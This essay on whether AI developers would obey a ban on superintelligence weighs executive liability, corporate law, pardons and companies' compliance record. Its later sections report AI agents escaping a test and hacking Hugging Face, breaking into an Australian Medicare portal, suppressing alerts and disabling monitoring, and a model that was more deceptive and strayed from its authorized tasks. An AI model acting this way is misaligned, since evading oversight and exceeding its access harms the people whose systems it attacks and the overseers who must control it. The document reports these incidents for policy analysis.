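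An AI department could copy this quite cheaply by requiring each developer to name one executive responsible for all computing power and another for testing. Those executives could not then claim that a forbidden run was somebody else's job, and might refuse to sign for machines they were not allowed to inspect. British regulators can also demand a bank's records and question its staff, which would be harder for a new department with few specialists.

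### Outside directors and founders

Personal liability would deter some leaders much more than others. The earlier $1 trillion company expects to gain $300 billion by cheating, and this example assumes that its leaders keep the gains even if the state dissolves it. An outside director with $5 million of its shares and $20 million in other savings would gain $1.5 million from the project, but would lose $25 million in a successful prosecution and lawsuit. The director should refuse if the chance of punishment is above 6% (1.5 ÷ 25). A founder with $130 billion in shares and $10 billion elsewhere would gain $39 billion and risk $140 billion, so the founder's threshold is about 28%, only slightly below the company's 30%. Only the prospect of prison would make the founder much more cautious than the company.

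Outside directors have the best reason to refuse, but they are also the easiest to keep uninformed. Helen Toner, a member of OpenAI's board until November 2023, later said that the directors learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. If executives can launch a public product without telling the board, they can probably hide an internal one. Directors who make a real effort to stay informed are not liable if executives deceive them.

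A founder with most of the votes can also replace directors who ask too many questions, though those directors could still go to the authorities.

Some evidence suggests that managers who own more of their company break the law less. Elhauge cites a study in which managers owned 8.38% of the typical company without a criminal conviction and 4.17% of the typical convicted one. He argues that large owners feel more shame and can more easily resist shareholders who want profit above all else. But the study captured only crimes that led to convictions, and Elhauge notes that the most profitable crimes are probably the least likely to do so. We also can't infer much about a founder who can outvote everyone else from a difference of a few percentage points.

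### Nevada, Texas and public benefit corporations

The state in which a company is incorporated sets its directors' duties, wherever its offices are. As of late 2025, four of the five main American developers were Delaware corporations:

| Developer | Incorporated in | Who has control |
|---|---|---|
| Google (Alphabet) | Delaware | Its two founders have a majority of the votes |
| Meta | Delaware | Zuckerberg has a majority of the votes |
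| OpenAI | Delaware, as a public benefit corporation | A nonprofit foundation appoints the board |
| Anthropic | Delaware, as a public benefit corporation | A trust elects most of the board, and the founders' company has 50.1% of the general shareholder vote |
| xAI | Nevada | Musk, through SpaceX, a Texas corporation that bought xAI in 2026 |

In Nevada, directors and officers normally owe damages only for intentional misconduct, fraud or a knowing violation of the law. An executive who knowingly ordered a forbidden project could still be liable there, but shareholders would have more trouble suing a board that had failed to look for one. Texas passed similar protections for listed companies in 2025. The state also lets these companies bar shareholders with less than 3% of the shares from suing on the company's behalf. At a $1 trillion company, a 3% stake would be worth $30 billion.

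Zuckerberg or Alphabet's founders could use their votes to move their company to either state. In a 2025 case about the travel company Tripadvisor, the Delaware Supreme Court made such moves easier by declining to examine them closely when no lawsuit was pending or threatened. A founder considering breaking the ban would therefore do best to move early. Moving would not protect anyone from federal prosecutors.

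OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, but this gives the public almost no power to make their directors put safety ahead of profit. Only shareholders can sue over how the board balances the two, and they generally need to own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. OpenAI is partly an exception, because the attorneys general of Delaware and California supervise the nonprofit that controls it.

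### Pardons and changes of government

A president can pardon people for federal crimes even before prosecutors charge them. In March 2025 President Trump pardoned Trevor Milton, the founder of the truck maker Nikola, whom a jury had convicted of defrauding investors. The same month he pardoned the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX and its founders. A president could therefore try to pardon both an AI company and its executives.

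Executives could not be sure of a pardon, however. Prosecutors generally have five years to bring federal charges, which is longer than a presidential term. For a violation in March 2028, they would have until March 2033, and by then two more presidents could have taken office. An executive whom a friendly administration chose not to prosecute would still need a pardon before it left office to be safe from the next one. A pardon would not stop shareholders or a receiver from suing for damages under state law.

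## How AI companies have behaved under rules that are hard to check

No AI executive is known to have had to choose between obeying a ban and risking prison. But the large developers have already dealt with government orders, reporting duties, copyright law and their own public promises. Their record is easier to read if it is sorted by whether outsiders could see a breach and whether the law required anything:

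| | The law required it | The company only promised it |
|---|---|---|
| **Outsiders could see a breach** | Cutting off access to two Anthropic models; getting permits for xAI's gas turbines | Publishing a safety report with each new model |
| **Outsiders could hardly see a breach** | Reporting dangerous incidents; not copying pirated books | Protecting models from theft; pausing training that became too dangerous |

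A ban on superintelligence would be legally binding and hard to check. The incident reports and the pirated books are therefore the closest comparisons, although the companies had much less to lose in those cases.

### An order that anyone could check

On the afternoon of June 12, 2026, Anthropic received an export control order to stop all foreign nationals from using its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's employees. The company turned both models off for every customer that day, including Americans.

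Anthropic obeyed a US government order to suspend access to Fable 5, although it thought the order was wrong. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said the government seemed to have learned of a way around the model's safeguards but had given only verbal evidence. Anthropic had reviewed a demonstration, which turned up a few minor software flaws that other public models could also find. The company argued that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. The government lifted the controls on June 30.

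The order was unusually easy to check, because any customer could type a question and see whether the model answered. Willful violations of export controls also carry up to 20 years in prison, the same maximum as in the Sanders and Casar bill. Anthropic had other reasons to avoid a fight. The Pentagon had already labeled it a security risk and, according to The Next Web, it had filed to sell shares to the public.

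The order was much harder to check inside the company, where a Canadian engineer could have kept using Mythos 5 without any customer noticing. There is no sign that this happened, but outsiders probably would not have seen one if it had.

The order reportedly came after Amazon shared a report with the Trump administration about a way to get past Mythos 5's safeguards, according to RANE (2026), a risk analysis firm. Amazon did this even though its stake in Anthropic gave it a reason to keep quiet, which is a point in favor of cloud providers as gatekeepers. But Amazon was reporting a security flaw, not a crime for which the state might dissolve Anthropic, in which Amazon had invested billions.

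OpenAI also gave way to the government that summer. Officials decided GPT-5.6 had abilities like those that had worried them in Anthropic's models, and Nolan reports that OpenAI had to delay the full release and split it into restricted tiers.

Companies do not always obey rules that outsiders can check, as xAI showed in Memphis, Tennessee. In 2024 it began powering a new data center there with gas turbines that had no air permits, and it later applied for permits for 15 of them. In spring 2025, the Southern Environmental Law Center published aerial thermal images showing 33 turbines running. xAI relied on an exemption for temporary equipment, which the county health department accepted and the law center disputed. The county granted permits for 15 turbines in July 2025. The turbines would have been hard to hide, but xAI had no need to hide them as long as the local regulator shared its reading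 of the rules.

### The first year of California's SB 53

California's SB 53 relies mostly on what companies write and report about themselves. Kodama and Chen (2026), in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, summarize the main duties of a large developer:

- It must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and then follow it.
- It must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.
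- It must regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risks from models it uses internally.

California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53. The law makes voluntary promises legally binding, but each developer decides what to promise in its own framework.

The first public accusation came in February 2026, within six weeks of the law taking effect. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework by releasing a programming model called GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model a high risk for cyberattacks, and the Midas Project argued that the framework therefore required extra safeguards against the model acting outside its developers' control. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long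 periods, which it believed this one could not. A spokesperson told Nolan (2026) that the company was "confident in our compliance".

Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the possible violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is" (Fortune, 2026). The attorney general's office said it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would not say whether it was investigating. Outsiders could see the release and read the framework, but they could not determine whether there had been a violation, because OpenAI had both written the disputed phrase and tested whether the model was independent enough for it to apply.

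The OpenAI models that escaped from a cybersecurity test in July broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the attack fell outside that law, SB 53. This seems to be because most categories of reportable incident require death, injury or a catastrophe, and the remaining one, which covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, excludes tests designed to provoke such deception. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 after the governor vetoed his stricter bill, called the narrower law a mistake.

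A month after the attack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had previously opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Alex Bores, a New York legislator, was skeptical of such statements because OpenAI had tried to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*).

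The framework rule could still apply to the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's safety policy defines a "critical" level of risk at which the company has pledged to pause development until it has better controls. Several outside experts told Fortune that the attack may have reached that level, and Nolan reports that OpenAI has not confirmed whether it did. The company paused parts of its frontier development anyway. Proving that OpenAI broke a legal duty by not pausing more would depend on the company's own measurements of its models.

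### What a subpoena added

Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation of the attack and served OpenAI with a subpoena in late September. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) adds that his department was monitoring the rest of the industry. He sued on November 16.

California Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and missed signs of the escape for weeks. According to his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days after the attack. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of AI agents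 during tests, but had publicly disclosed only 27. Bonta also accuses the company of stonewalling, mostly by answering his subpoenas with blog posts and redacted messages.

No court has yet tested these allegations. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit seems to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major developer has found. He said the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem, including by publishing technical reports.

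If the figures are right, investigators learned of about three times as many incidents as OpenAI had disclosed publicly. That is evidence for giving a regulator legal power to demand answers, even if the answers are incomplete. It also shows that a regulator could infer little from what a company chooses to publish.

Bonta brought the case under two older laws, on unfair competition and public nuisance. The first allows a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, and he is suing both OpenAI's business and its foundation. If a court counted every incident once against each of them, the penalty would be

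80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000.

A court might count many more violations, perhaps one for each customer OpenAI misled, and Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the conduct. But a purely calculating company would hardly notice these penalties if it had nothing else to fear. OpenAI may care more about the court orders Bonta is seeking, which could change how it tests its models, and about the 15 states that have jointly demanded answers, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

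In October, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it used internally had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring. Because this happened outside a test, California's SB 53 may have required OpenAI to report it to the state within 15 days. Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI did so, because the law keeps these reports confidential. The state will publish only anonymous summaries, starting in 2027. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes how New York and Illinois have also built their laws on safety frameworks and incident reports, so regulators there will also depend on self-reporting.

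### Europe's code of practice

The European Union's AI Act imposes safety duties on developers of the most capable models, and a code of practice gives them a recognized way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the code in summer 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and complained that other parts would harm innovation.

Meta refused to sign the code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the act. Meta is still bound by the act. Kodama and Chen note that a company that doesn't sign the code has to show its compliance some other way, and may receive more requests for information and for access to its models.

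Signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days and a death within ten. They must also arrange outside evaluations of most new frontier models and give the evaluators enough time, typically at least 20 business days. But the European Commission could not enforce any of this until August 2026, a year after the duties began. The Hugging Face attack took place a few weeks before then.

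We can learn little about secret violations from who signed the code, because a company could join in 2025 or, like Meta, stay out without risking a fine for a year. Companies' behavior became more informative once the Commission could fine them up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $100 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $3 billion.

### The Medicare breach in Australia

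In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government portal containing data from Medicare, the public health insurance system. According to the Australian magazine Information Age, the government did not find out until September. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". His government began planning stricter rules for AI.

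It is less clear whether OpenAI broke a law by not telling Australia sooner. Australia's privacy law requires an organization to notify the regulator and the people affected when someone gets into personal information it holds and serious harm is likely. That duty fell on whoever held the Medicare data, not on the intruder. Australia's critical infrastructure rules likewise require a system's operator to report attacks on it. Neither set of rules was written for a foreign company whose software had committed the intrusion and which might be the only party to know about it.

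California's reporting rule probably did not apply either, since nobody seems to have been hurt. The European code defines a serious incident more broadly, but the Commission could not yet enforce the code in June, and a report to the Commission would not necessarily have reached the Australian government.

OpenAI may thus have kept Australia uninformed for part of the summer without breaking any duty to report. The three months also include the time OpenAI took to discover the breach. Bonta's complaint mentions attacks on "foreign government databases storing sensitive health information" that came to light only after the Hugging Face attack, which suggests that OpenAI did not notice them at once. If so, a strict deadline would have helped only partly, because deadlines like California's start when the company discovers the incident.

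### Seven million pirated books

AI companies' use of pirated books is the best evidence of how they behave when a law binds them, money is at stake and nobody is monitoring them. Copyright law forbids copying a book without permission unless an exception applies, and the main exception in the United States is fair use. Developers wanted books as training material because they contain long stretches of well-edited writing.

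In early 2021 Ben Mann, one of Anthropic's founders, downloaded Books3, a collection of almost 200,000 pirated books. That June he downloaded at least five million more copies from Library Genesis, a pirate site, and in July 2022 Anthropic downloaded at least two million from another pirate site. The company knew the copies were pirated. Dario Amodei wanted to avoid what he called the "legal/practice/business slog" of getting books lawfully.

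Buying the books Anthropic pirated would have been expensive for a young company. At an assumed $15 each, seven million copies would cost about $105 million, and Anthropic had raised only $124 million in its first large funding round. By 2024 it had far more money and had become less enthusiastic about training on pirated books "for legal reasons". It hired a former manager of Google's book-scanning project and spent many millions of dollars on printed books. It cut off their bindings and scanned them, but kept the pirated copies as well.

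Three authors sued Anthropic in August 2024, and their lawyers gained access to its internal records. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training a model on books was fair use but keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not. He described such piracy as "inherently, irredeemably infringing". Anthropic then faced a trial over the library, with roughly 480,000 works at issue. Copyright law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each work that someone deliberately copies, or up to about $72 billion in total.

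Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per work, and agreed to destroy the pirated files. It did not admit wrongdoing. Its deputy general counsel, Aparna Sridhar, said that the court had approved the company's approach to training and that the settlement would resolve the authors' "remaining legacy claims".

Anthropic's penalty for pirating books was about 14 times the assumed cost of buying them. But it came four years after the first large download, and by then investors valued the company at $183 billion, so it paid less than 1% of its value. If piracy helped Anthropic survive and grow in 2021, its founders would probably make the same choice again on purely financial grounds. We cannot know how much it helped, because without piracy Anthropic might have raised more money or managed with fewer books.

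Meta behaved similarly. Court records show that its employees discussed the legal danger of using Library Genesis, and that one said using a company laptop to download pirated files "doesn't feel right". According to an internal memo, the team got approval after raising the matter with "MZ", evidently Mark Zuckerberg. In the memo, employees also proposed not disclosing Meta's use of the collection and warned that press coverage might weaken the company's position with regulators. Meta argued that the copying was fair use. In June 2025 another judge, Vince Chhabria, ruled in its favor on training, mainly because the plaintiffs had presented too little evidence that the training harmed the market for their books.

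At both companies, several people knew about the downloads and some had doubts, but lawsuits revealed most of the details. This fits the pessimists' account better than the optimists'. But copying books is much less alarming than building a forbidden superintelligence, and many engineers believed the copying was or should be legal. Meta had also named Books3 in a 2023 research paper, which a company hiding a serious crime would be unlikely to do.

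### Promises with no law behind them

In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and nine more companies joined later. They promised, among other things, to test their models for dangers before release, let outsiders report weaknesses, help people recognize AI-generated content, and protect unreleased models from theft.

Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani scored all 16 companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). They broke each commitment into criteria and searched for public evidence that a company had met them. OpenAI scored highest overall, at 83%, and the average was slightly above half. On protecting models from theft, the average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

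A zero means the researchers found no public evidence that met their criteria, though the company may still have protected its models. Companies have some good reasons to keep their security measures secret, so the security score probably understates what they do. Scores in other areas may overstate obedience, since a company can publish a policy and ignore it. The scores best measure whether outsiders could tell that a company was keeping its word, and for model security outsiders mostly could not.

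Companies also interpret their promises in their own favor when a breach is visible. Google had promised to publish a report on the abilities and limits of each significant new model. It made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 but didn't publish the report for several weeks, explaining that the release was "experimental". Sixty British legislators later accused Google of breaking a similar pledge, which it denied.

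In July 2023, OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control superintelligence. This promise was hard for outsiders to check, and they heard that it had been broken only the following May, as the team was breaking up. Fortune reported then, citing people familiar with the team, that the team had never received nearly that much computing power and that managers had repeatedly refused its requests.

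### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic made the promise that most resembles a ban. In its 2023 safety policy, it committed to stop training more capable models if its safety measures fell behind the models' abilities. In February 2026 it replaced this with a weaker commitment to consider a delay if its leaders believed both that Anthropic was ahead in the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

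Anthropic pointed out that its competitors were "blazing ahead" and argued that a careful developer that dropped out would leave frontier development to less careful ones. It also promised to publish regular reports on the risks of its models and to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts.

Anthropic made this change publicly, and nobody has shown that it broke the old promise while that promise was in force. This counts somewhat in its favor, because a company willing to cheat could have kept the impressive wording and ignored it. But Anthropic made the change as the promise was becoming more likely to require a sacrifice. A company cannot rewrite a criminal statute itself, though it can lobby Congress to do so. An AI developer that had just dropped its own promise to pause because rivals kept going would probably make the same argument to Congress.

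SB 53 might not have prevented the change. Anthropic treats its safety policy as voluntary and has published a separate framework to comply with SB 53. A company can change even its SB 53 framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change.

### Restraint that no law required

Both leading developers slowed down in the second half of 2026, although no statute clearly required it. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its head of safety, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers intend. According to Reuters, the Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to its authorized tasks.

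OpenAI gave up sales by shelving the release, and outsiders could not have known the test results if it had released the model and kept quiet about them. But California was already investigating the company, and another accident would have been very damaging. OpenAI had also already trained the model, and a ban would be meant to stop companies from training such models. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

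Anthropic went further. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that the company stopped training some unreleased models for several weeks during the summer, after two incidents in which its models took unauthorized actions. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each team had to meet set conditions before returning to its old job.

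On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said no particular incident prompted the decision. The company wanted time to protect its models better and improve their alignment. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company moved more than 100 technical employees to this work from the teams that make models more capable.

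Amodei called Anthropic's delay in training its latest AI model substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. He said he would extend it if safety had not improved enough by January. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The announcement may not have caused the rise, but investors evidently did not panic over a short delay.

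Other figures make the delay look smaller. METR, the nonprofit with evaluators inside Anthropic, estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If that pace holds, a year with six lost weeks would still bring

46 weeks × 2 = 92 weeks

of progress at the old rate. The delay also applies only to the first stage of training, so other research can continue in the meantime.

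Amodei does not accept the purpose of a ban. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay that announced the delay, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to think AI could not be built safely. He proposes compulsory testing and "speed limits" on AI that improves itself. A company might willingly obey such rules and still resent a permanent prohibition, so Anthropic's willingness to accept a six-week delay is weak evidence of whether it would give up superintelligence for good.

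### Laws that already carried prison terms

Copyright law also threatens individuals with up to five years in prison for a first offense if they deliberately copy books for commercial gain and the copies are numerous and valuable enough. No prosecutor is known to have charged anyone at Anthropic or Meta over the pirated books. The threat of prison did not stop the downloads, but Anthropic took only hours to obey the export order, which threatened violators with up to 20 years.

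The clarity of the rule and the risk of being caught probably explain more of the difference than the longer prison sentence does. The export order named two models and made clear what the company had to do, and customers would have noticed at once if it disobeyed. Executives who downloaded books could hope that nobody would find out, and that a court would call it fair use if someone did. A ban on superintelligence would put AI companies in a position none has faced yet, because executives could still hope to keep a project secret but would find it harder to believe that a large forbidden training run was legal.

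The public record probably makes AI companies look worse than they are, because compliance is rarely reported. For example, a developer that considered downloading books from the pirated-book site Library Genesis in 2021 and decided against it would not have been in the news.

The authors who sued Anthropic each owned a copyright, so they could claim damages and use the lawsuit to search the company's files. Few people would have that advantage under a ban, and a secret training run might leave nobody with a reason to sue.

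These cases are least informative about how individuals would behave under a ban. Neither the Meta employee who felt uneasy about the downloads nor the colleagues who approved them risked 20 years in prison. If they had, some might have refused, and others might have been more careful not to put their doubts in writing.
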